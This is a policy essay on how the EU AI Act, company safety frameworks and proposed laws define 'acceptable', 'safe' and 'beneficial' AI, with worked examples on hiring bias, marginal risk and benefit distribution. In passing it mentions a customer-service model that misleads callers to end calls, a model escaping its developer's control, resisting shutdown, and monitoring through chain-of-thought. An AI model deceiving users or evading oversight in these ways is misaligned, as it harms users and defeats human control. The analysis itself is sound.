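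The Code is more specific about who inside the company should decide. Companies must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers this commitment and includes a detailed checklist for allocating these responsibilities. Nobody has written a comparable checklist for deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

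If the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, thinks a company has set its tiers too leniently, it can demand documents and evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can contest a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

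These powers make the Commission a stronger check on model developers than any body is on most providers of high-risk systems. But its officials have no numerical limit to enforce, so they would have to persuade a court that 30 points was too high by arguing about what society should tolerate, which the company could dispute.

### Engineers and fundamental rights

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about how the standards are made. Its complaint went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC for standards that would help minimise risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry in September 2025, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote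 that the two bodies would therefore have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

The campaigners' strongest evidence is a count of JTC 21's members. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that 55 per cent of 143 members represented companies or consultancies, 16 per cent came from academia and 9 per cent from civil society. The count comes from the campaigners themselves, and it doesn't show who does the drafting. Official figures would be better, but when the campaigners asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, its staff replied in August 2025 that they held no documents showing them.

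This kind of imbalance is likely even if nobody tries to capture the committee. CEN and CENELEC don't pay the experts, and national bodies typically charge a membership fee. A large software company can treat an engineer's months on a committee as a business expense, while a small charity may have to give up other work. The EU funds some civil-society groups to take part, and the Commission says this process has exceptionally many civil-society experts. But if other committees have hardly any, those experts could still be heavily outnumbered.

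Outsiders also struggle to follow the arguments. The experts may not disclose their discussions or working drafts, and the minutes go only to participants. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) nevertheless describes transparency as a key principle of standard-setting. On 27 November 2026, Anjinho called for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

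Even a balanced committee of engineers would have to reconcile two ways of judging harm. Risk managers can weigh a small harm to some people against a large benefit to others. Fundamental-rights lawyers ask whether an interference with a particular person's right is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and a benefit to someone else doesn't automatically justify it. JTC 21 has addressed this problem in an annex to the risk-management draft, with a section on criteria for interferences with fundamental rights. The annex is "informative", which in standards means that it gives guidance but imposes no requirements.

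The campaigners' complaint therefore needs adjusting, because the engineers in JTC 21 have mostly avoided deciding what level of risk to rights is acceptable. They have left that decision to each provider, which is less accountable than the committee because national standards bodies have to vote on what the committee writes but will not vote on a company's own criteria.

### What the Commission and the courts can correct

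The provider sets the level of acceptable risk whether or not it uses a harmonised standard, so the choice makes less difference here than either side of the debate over standards suggests. Defenders of the system point out that the standards are voluntary, and that a provider can interpret the Act for itself and show compliance in another way. According to the Ombudsman's letter, following the standard can in practice be a company's only way to demonstrate compliance.

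The European Commission can also refuse to cite a standard. It told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials are registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21, and that about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. If Parliament or a member state objects to a standard after citation, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference. But it considers itself "not empowered to interfere" with technical content as long as the drafters have followed the procedure and the standard matches the law. A standard that leaves the level of risk to the provider arguably matches a law that sets no level, so the Commission's review may not catch that the level is missing.

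Article 41 gives the Commission a stronger power, which is to write "common specifications" under certain conditions if the standards bodies fail to deliver on time or their standards don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards. Commission officials could use them to set, for instance, how large a gap in error rates a recruitment system may have, but they would have to defend the figure to employers, trade unions and 27 governments. As of July 2025, Pouget and colleagues had seen no public sign that the Commission meant to use the power.

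In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it, and that the Court can therefore interpret it. The case arose when a youth centre in Dublin cracked because pyrite in the crushed stone under its floors had swelled. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the European standard for such stone. The Court also pointed to the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail.

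In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations wanted free access to harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, which the Commission had refused because the standards were under copyright. Euronews (2024) reported that the judges overturned the refusal because they found an overriding public interest in disclosure. People should be able to read the law that binds them, including technical standards like these.

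These rulings help most when a standard contains a rule that a judge can apply, such as a limit that crushed stone must meet. If the AI standard contains only a duty to set criteria, the judge can check that the provider set some, followed the process and kept records. To go further, the judge would have to decide what "acceptable" means in Article 9. The Court of Justice can do that, but only once somebody brings a case.

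### A hiring system with a known gap

Suppose a company in Germany sells software that screens job applications. In tests with 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women, it wrongly rejects 100 of the men and 140 of the women, a gap of four percentage points. The company can retrain the software so that it wrongly rejects 130 of each. That would close the gap but raise the total number of wrong rejections from 240 to 260.

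The Act covers this product. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), screening CVs and ranking candidates are typical high-risk uses, and the rules may still apply when a human makes the final decision. Article 9 requires the residual risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The original version has the lower overall risk if the company counts wrong rejections, but the retrained version removes the hazard of unequal treatment. The Act does not rank the two versions.

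The company therefore decides first. The original version, with its gap of four percentage points, passes if the company sets the limit at five and fails if it sets the limit at three. The company already knows the gap, so it has an obvious reason to prefer five. JTC 21 is also drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, which AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* page lists. Such a standard could require a particular way of measuring the gap, but somebody would still have to decide how large the gap may be. For recruitment software, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside certifier has to agree to its limit.

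An employer who buys the software decides next. The instructions must, where appropriate, describe how the system performs for particular groups, so the employer could learn of the gap and buy something else, or could ignore the instructions.

The Bundesnetzagentur, the Federal Network Agency, will supervise the Act in Germany and might be the first authority to look at the gap. If the company follows a cited standard, the agency must initially presume that it complies. But under Article 40 the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the legal requirement. The agency could argue that a standard that sets no level of acceptable risk covers the method of judging but not the judgement itself. It could also act under Article 82, which says that an authority that finds a compliant system still poses a risk to fundamental rights must require the company to deal with it.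 If the company challenged such an order, a German court would have to consider the four points, and it could ask the Court of Justice what "acceptable" means.

A rejected woman could reach a court sooner by suing the employer under equality law, which doesn't depend on the AI Act's timetable. EU law prohibits an apparently neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer shows that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The judge would apply that test rather than ask whether the risk was acceptable. The retrained version would help her, because it suggests that the employer could have screened applicants without the gap. But she would need to know about the gap to bring the claim. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 86 will entitle people in her position to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but not expressly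 to its error rates for men and women.

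## "Safe" in rules and company frameworks for frontier models

Developers of general-purpose models can't set a tolerable risk for every use, so they and their regulators have mostly defined "safe" in other ways. Four definitions are common. An aligned model pursues the goals its developer intended. A model is below a dangerous-capability threshold if it lacks a particular skill, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. It is adequately safeguarded if refusals, filters, monitoring and security prevent serious harm even though it has such a skill. Its marginal risk is low if it adds little to the danger from models, websites and textbooks already available.

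These meanings can conflict, so an official could defend calling the same model safe or unsafe. For example, a model might do what its developer wants in every test and also be better than most professionals at breaking into computer networks. It would be aligned but above any sensible threshold for cyber skills. Whether it is adequately safeguarded depends partly on how well it can tell a hospital's security team from criminals posing as one. If a rival already sells a model with the same skills to the public, this model's marginal risk is small.

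The answer can also change while the model stays the same. If the rival withdraws its product, the marginal risk rises. If a thief copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network), the thief can run the model without the company's filters and account checks.

A weak model can be unsafe because it is misaligned. For example, a customer-service model may have learned to tell callers whatever ends the call soonest, and its developer can still truthfully report that it passed every test for dangerous capabilities. Alignment also depends on whose goals count. If a fraudster trains a model to write convincing fake bank letters, the model is aligned with its developer's goals.

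### Company promises and state laws

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The commitments did not define "intolerable", and each company set its own thresholds in a safety framework. Legislators later wrote similar terms into law.

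| Text | Governing words | What the text defines | Who applies the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | "intolerable" risk | No level | Each company |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2024 edition | risks "below acceptable levels" | Capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards | Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 edition | safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Severe harm: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
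| California's SB 53 (2025) | "foreseeable and material risk" | Catastrophe: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | The developer, with the state's Attorney General as enforcer |

A cyberattack that caused $20 billion in damage would be 20 times California's limit but well below OpenAI's. These limits measure only the size of the harm, whereas engineers define risk by probability as well as severity. A model with a one in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone kill a million people would cause an average of 100 deaths a year. California's law does not specify whether a risk that unlikely is "material".

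SB 53 also doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework with their own thresholds and safeguards. The Attorney General can seek penalties from a company that breaks its own framework, so a company is legally safer following lenient rules than breaking strict ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic backed the bill before it passed because the company thought the federal government was moving too slowly.

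In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court would eventually have had to decide what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

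California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney drafted it in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI developers. The Attorney General would have approved certifiers whose plans ensured "acceptable" mitigation of risk, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits. The legislature would thus have left the Attorney General, and then a private certifier that developers could choose, to decide what "acceptable" meant.

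System cards, the reports companies publish with new models, show how the companies apply their own terms. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with biological weapons. But it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The case for calling the model safe then depended on whether those safeguards were good enough.

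A company can change what its safety policy requires it to do as easily as it can change the policy's key terms. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards.

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing the accord as an agreement to establish standards and best practices "to improve the safety of their systems". Under that description, a company could keep its promise by making a very dangerous model slightly less dangerous. The signatories accepted outside auditors, but the companies have yet to write the standards those auditors would use.

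### OpenAI's "sufficient safeguards"

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for such standards by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They want evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and they want a developer that reaches a capability threshold to show that "sufficient safeguards are in place" before going further. The proposal combines two of the four meanings of "safe", since a model needs no further proof below the threshold and adequate safeguards above it.

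Requiring a developer to demonstrate this is stricter than letting it proceed until somebody proves danger, but OpenAI does not define "sufficient". It wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing. Developers now monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Monitorability is useful, but a model can be easy to monitor and still dangerous, for example if someone reads its clear plan for a cyberattack only after the attack has happened.

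Altman and Brockman concede that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", but they don't say whose. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post does not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) had found similar gaps in OpenAI's June policy proposal, which was far more specific about overriding state laws than about measurement methods, thresholds or assessors.

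### Perplexity measures capability

OpenAI wants to define its capability thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually came next in a text. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, 1.39, is the log-perplexity, and *e* raised to that power, 4, is the perplexity. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might have given each token a probability of 1/2, for a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

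OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure on 22 November. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives his figures, which OpenAI measured on samples of its own code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the later model. A small difference in the score can therefore accompany a large difference in capability.

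The score contains almost no information about safety, because OpenAI takes it from the base model, before the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. If two companies started with the same base model, and one trained it to refuse requests for nerve agents while the other trained it to answer them, both would report the same perplexity. A base model also gets a lower (better) score on a nerve agent recipe when it predicts the next step more accurately. Pachocki wants to use the score to decide when developers should stop until they can monitor their models better. He does not claim that a low score makes a model safe.

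Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of capability. As thezvi notes, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from training after the base model was finished. A regulatory limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score might have done little to stop GPT-5.2.

Comparing companies is even harder, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same sentence the same overall probability, with a negative logarithm of 12. If one splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 12, their log-perplexities are 1.2 and 1.0, so the second looks more intelligent although it predicted the sentence no better. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, but the scores would still depend on training data, since a model that has seen a lot of similar code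 will predict OpenAI's code better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks the companies' scores are not directly comparable.

Using perplexity to limit how smart AI becomes "relative to people" is also difficult because people are worse than even small language models at guessing the next token, so their scores are not a useful measure of human intelligence. Somebody would have to choose a number by looking at what models with various scores can do, which is how Pachocki arrived at his window of 0.68 to 0.7.

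In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, Pachocki asks for an industry standard that sets a first limit and states concretely what developers must achieve before passing it. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. But according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he does not specify how to measure success or who would verify it. Developers would have a precise number for when to stop but no defined test for when they could resume.

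### Anthropic's two tests for blocking a model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him as adding that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that the right choices "can make them very small". This notion of safety is relative, like the engineers', though Amodei gives no figure for "very small". Thezvi objects that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that careful work can reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

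Amodei proposes five rules. Companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and authorities could block releases that pose "unacceptable risks", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Finally, authorities could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

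The last rule is close to OpenAI's principle, and "matching" is as open to interpretation as "sufficient". The main difference is that Amodei wants a law under which public authorities can overrule a company. InfoCom also reports that companies would remain liable for injuries under ordinary tort law even if they had followed the rules. A judge or jury could therefore find a company negligent even if a regulator had considered its safeguards sufficient.

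An official can enforce the waiting period without deciding whether a model is safe, although someone has to decide whether it is "significantly" more capable than the last one. Anthropic has promised to try a wait of only 14 days itself. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress, so for now it still judges its own safeguards.

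A draft bill that Anthropic had earlier shown to members of Congress was much narrower. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. An outside evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to report it to the Department of Commerce. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

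Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) argues that this threshold is too high and leaves out harms such as fraud. The government could not use the bill to block a model that criminals had used to cheat 20,000 people out of $100,000 each, a total loss of $2 billion. Anthropic's own policy framework from June covered four kinds of catastrophic risk, including AI that speeds up AI development (Quartz, 2026). The draft bill left that one out, and Amodei's waiting period addressed it again.

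The word "imminent" might restrict the government more than the figures do. If a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen and its refusals were easy to bypass, but nobody knew of a plot to use it, a judge might well find no imminent risk. Yet the model would clearly fit the description given by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the aim was to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". He agreed that parts of the draft could be improved.

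The choice of words matters more because the draft would replace state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The article also reports that Democrats have largely resisted efforts to weaken the safeguards enacted by California, Illinois and New York. Amodei's later outline would let states go further than federal law. Some politicians want to go further than either version. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026), Representative Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", a phrase that a court would also need defined.

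### The case against the developers' vocabulary

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers use "safety" in ways that contradict safety engineering, and that this lowers the standards for dangerous systems. They call this "safety revisionism". They are most concerned about military uses but expect military standards to influence civilian ones. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies.

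Khlaaf and West argue that tests of alignment and capability examine a model's goals and skills in general, whereas a safety engineer asks whether a system could do harm in a particular job and place. A model can therefore pass the tests and still be unfit for the job. They contrast these tests with safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective function may fail when someone needs it. The limit is once in ten times at the lowest level and once in 10,000 at the highest. If an army used a model to recognise ambulances so that nobody fired at them, and the model missed one in five, it would not reach even the lowest level. Testers who checked only whether the model would help to build a bioweapon or resist being switched off would not discover this.

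Khlaaf and West also object to who sets the limit. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let society's representatives decide which ones to accept. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use, traditionally shows that the system meets a limit derived from that decision. Khlaaf and West criticise Google DeepMind's framework for using the safety case to set the limit, because the people arguing that a model is safe enough then also decide how safe it has to be.

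The company frameworks support this second complaint, since OpenAI decides what "sufficiently" means and Anthropic decided what was "acceptable". The claim that the new vocabulary has lowered the standard is harder to support. Nobody had set a limit on how often a chatbot may help someone make poison, so a developer who tests for this has added a check. The claim is strongest where developers move a general-purpose model into a field that already has strict limits, such as weapons or power stations, and offer general tests instead of meeting those limits.

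Safety engineering can't take over the whole task either, because engineers have traditionally left deliberate harm to security specialists. Khlaaf and West reply that fears of misuse are not new, citing nuclear proliferation and cybercrime. But governments have controlled proliferation mainly through inspections and export controls, which don't depend on reactor failure rates. Khlaaf and West accept that capability tests can be useful if testers apply systematic safety thinking to them.

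### Models without a fixed use

Other specialists have tried to bring the competing definitions together. More than 45 of them met in San Francisco in November 2024 for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. The resulting report, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), describes a gap between Trust and Safety, the field that protects users of online platforms from abusive people and content, and Responsible AI. The two fields use different terms and different frameworks for harm and risk, which makes it hard for them to learn from each other.

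François and colleagues distinguish risk and harm from hazards, the sources of harm. They mention transcription software that invented medical treatments and put them in patients' records. The invented treatment is the hazard, the risk is that a doctor will act on it, and the harm is what then happens to the patient. A developer can reduce the hazard by improving the model, and a hospital can reduce the risk by having doctors check the notes while they still remember the consultation. Like Habli, François and colleagues see safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model.

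The participants also see openness as a way to make AI safer, because outsiders can examine an open model and build their own protections. A regulator who defines "safe" as adequately safeguarded may conclude that openness makes AI less safe, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the developer's safeguards. They could disagree about whether publishing a model was safe even if they agreed on how it behaves.

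François and colleagues compare a general-purpose system to a hammer, which people can use well, carelessly or as a weapon. They compare a system built for harmful purposes to a weapon. The comparison helps developers answer Khlaaf and West, because a tolerable level of risk depends on context, and the developer doesn't know whether its customers will use the model to suggest recipes or insulin doses.

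Khlaaf and West draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact and would assess AI separately for each use. Aviation authorities do something similar when they certify a particular aircraft design under requirements for its type. They have no test for vehicles in general. This approach would work well for a hospital, which knows its patients and can refuse to buy the model. It would work badly for decisions to train or release a model, because those come before most of the uses, and it would miss criminal uses because criminals won't submit them for assessment.

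A regulator could avoid part of the problem by treating a type of misuse as a context. For example, a rule might limit how much six months of the model's help may raise the chance that a novice with no laboratory training makes a pathogen. Hospital regulators would still decide about insulin. California's list of catastrophic incidents is a step in this direction, but it sets no limit on probability.

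### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

A limit on how much a model may raise the novice's chances needs a baseline. Developers often use what is already available, which is reasonable for a single decision, because if ten companies offer the same dangerous help, stopping an eleventh will protect hardly anyone. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after judging that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar exception, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

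When every release becomes part of the baseline for the next, the total risk can grow large even if a regulator applies its limit correctly to each model. Suppose that before any of these models existed, the chance of a catastrophic attack was one in 1,000 per year, and that the regulator approves any model that raises the current risk by no more than 10 per cent. If each new model raises it by exactly 10 per cent, the annual risk after *n* releases is 1.1ⁿ in 1,000, which is 2.6 in 1,000 after 10 releases and 10.8 in 1,000 after 25.

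A fixed baseline would prevent this. If the regulator capped the total at twice the original risk, the first seven models would pass and the eighth would fail. The eighth developer would rightly complain that its model raised the risk by the same percentage as the others. The regulator would protect the public by favouring the companies that came first, unless it made all eight reduce their risks.

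California's SB 53 sets a partly fixed baseline. It does not count a model's output towards catastrophic risk if the same information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous instructions by showing that a rival's model gives them too. But if someone posts the rival's answer on an ordinary website, the developer could argue that the website is such a source.

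## "Beneficial": to whom, and compared with what

"Beneficial" needs a baseline as much as "safe" does, because a benefit is an improvement on something. Whoever applies the word also has to decide whose gains count, whether those gains can make up for other people's losses, and when to judge the result. How much trouble these decisions cause depends on how the word is used. Some texts use "beneficial" or "benefit" to state a purpose, some to create a duty to share benefits, and some to mark an exception to a ban.

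### Stating a purpose

More than 5,700 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference on beneficial AI. The first sets the goal of research as "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence", but none of the principles defines "beneficial". Under another, AI should benefit "as many people as possible", and under the next, the prosperity it creates should benefit "all of humanity". These goals differ, since a policy that helped seven billion people and ruined one billion might achieve the former if no other policy helped more people, but could not achieve the latter.

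Governments have used the word in much the same way. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) encourages states to promote such systems "for the benefit of all". It covers only non-military AI. It explains "safe, secure and trustworthy" with other words that are open to interpretation, including "human-centric", "ethical" and "responsible", and doesn't explain "benefit". The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which would have been harder if the text had specified whose benefit comes first.

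The mission in OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but it does not define "safe" or "beneficial". An outsider could therefore make a fair attempt at judging whether OpenAI had built AGI, but the Charter gives no criteria for judging whether that AGI had benefited everyone.

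OpenAI has also changed the wording of its mission statement. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, it said it wanted to benefit "humanity as a whole" and for AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" (Fortune, 2026). *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that by 2024 only one sentence remained, the promise that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The new wording suggests that nobody loses, whereas humanity could benefit "as a whole" even if some people lost. However, it no longer mentions safety or an even distribution.

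A purpose can have legal force even if it is vague. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that OpenAI's founders gave it a legally enforceable duty to put the public's interests above those of investors. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued on similar grounds and accused OpenAI's leaders of enriching themselves from a charity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that Musk plans to appeal and that the verdict concerned timing, not whether OpenAI had acted lawfully. Even a ruling on the merits might have done little to clarify "benefits all of humanity", because a judge can find that officers pocketed a charity's money without deciding what would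 benefit humanity.

### Creating a duty to share

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems whose development takes more than 10^24 FLOP. Under Article VII, states would work together in good faith so that the "potential benefits" of "safe and beneficial" AI are "distributed globally". Article I defines several terms, including "artificial intelligence", "compute" and "whistleblower", but not "safe" or "beneficial".

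The draft borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Article V of the NPT, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, has a similar but far more specific clause on the "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions". It names the recipients (member states without nuclear weapons), forbids discrimination among them, and requires the charge for the explosive devices to be as low as possible, with nothing added for research and development. Miotti's Article VII specifies no recipients, price or quantity, so a country whose companies sold chatbot subscriptions abroad at full price could argue that it was already distributing the benefits globally.

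The words "safe and beneficial" in Article VII also limit the duty to share. A government with a system that finds flaws in software could refuse to share it by calling it too dangerous to fit that description. If the same words marked an exception to a ban, the government would want to argue that the system did fit. Under a treaty that used the words in both ways without defining them, the government could try to make both arguments about the same system.

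*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by a Canadian think tank, offers a more detailed plan. Its objective, "beneficial, safe and inclusive AI on behalf of all humanity", is as open as the others, but it divides the task of achieving the benefits into three problems that states could negotiate separately. First, many people lack access to AI (only 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91 per cent in Europe). Second, companies have too little reason to make some things that would help everyone, such as certain vaccines. Third, a few owners may receive most of the income from AI.

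For the last problem, Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite the Windfall Clause, a proposed commitment by AI companies to donate all profits above a threshold, such as 1 per cent of world output. World output is well over $100 trillion a year, so a company with $1 trillion in annual profit would owe nothing. That threshold may be too lenient, but an accountant could apply it, and critics can argue for a lower one. The clause would still leave open who should receive the money.

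### Marking an exception to a ban

The last Asilomar principle allows developers to build superintelligence "only" if it serves widely shared ethical ideals and is "for the benefit of all humanity", not of a single country or company. If a legislature enacted it, an official would have to stop any project that didn't qualify. A company with shareholders might be disqualified immediately, or it might reply that shareholders can profit from something that benefits everyone.

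The official would also have to decide whether "for the benefit of" refers to the developer's aims or to the results. These can differ, because a well-meaning developer can build something harmful and one that cares only about money can build something that cures malaria. The invented clause, "only safe and beneficial systems may be trained", also sets out an exception, but it seems to refer to results, which nobody can observe before training.

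Miotti's draft avoids this difficulty in its most important decision, when to lift the ban, by not requiring evidence that anybody would benefit. An international agency would study how to ensure that powerful AI is developed only "for the benefit of the whole of humanity". But it could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could "safely build and deploy" human-level AI and superintelligence.

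### Four choices and a worked example

An official who applies "beneficial" as a test has to choose whose benefit counts, what to compare the system with, whether to add up gains and losses across everyone or look at each person, and whether to judge by forecasts or results.

A hypothetical translation system affects three groups of equal size. Group A, its owners and business customers, gains 100. Group B, members of the public who use it occasionally, gains 10. Group C, professional translators, loses 30. The unit could be income or a broader measure of how well people's lives go. One test of "beneficial" requires a net gain, and a stricter one requires that nobody be worse off.

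| Comparison | A | B | C | Net | Net gain? | Nobody worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With today | +100 | +10 | −30 | +80 | Yes | No |
| With a future in which C loses 40 anyway | +100 | +10 | +10 | +120 | Yes | Yes |
| With today, after A pays C 30 | +70 | +10 | 0 | +80 | Yes | Yes |
| With today, leaving C out | +100 | +10 | not counted | +110 | Yes | Yes |

A national regulator could leave C out without breaking any rule if the translators live abroad and the law refers only to benefits for the country's own people, though this may look like cheating. A promise to benefit "all of humanity" at least rules out that omission.

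The second row depends on a prediction. If translators would lose 40 without the system, for example because demand is falling, they are 10 better off with it. But the developer has a strong incentive to predict large losses for them without the system. It could say that a rival is about to release a similar system, and the rival could say the same about the developer. Each system would then be beneficial compared with the other, although the translators would lose nothing if neither company released one. Companies that judge marginal risk by what their rivals have released face the same temptation.

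Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expresses both views on adding up gains and losses. He expects AI to be "hugely beneficial on the whole", which the first row satisfies, and wants a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life", which the translators might not have. Neither test is attractive on its own. Requiring that nobody be worse off could let one translator's small loss block a cure for cancer, while a system judged only on net gain would still pass if C lost 109. Adding up also requires a common unit. If the unit is money and A is rich, a gain of 100 may improve A's life less than a loss of 30 damages C's.

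The third row shows the effect of a duty to share. The system's gains are large enough for A to compensate C, but the translators avoid a loss only if A actually pays. A rule on distribution can therefore make a system pass the stricter test when it would otherwise fail, without any change to the system.

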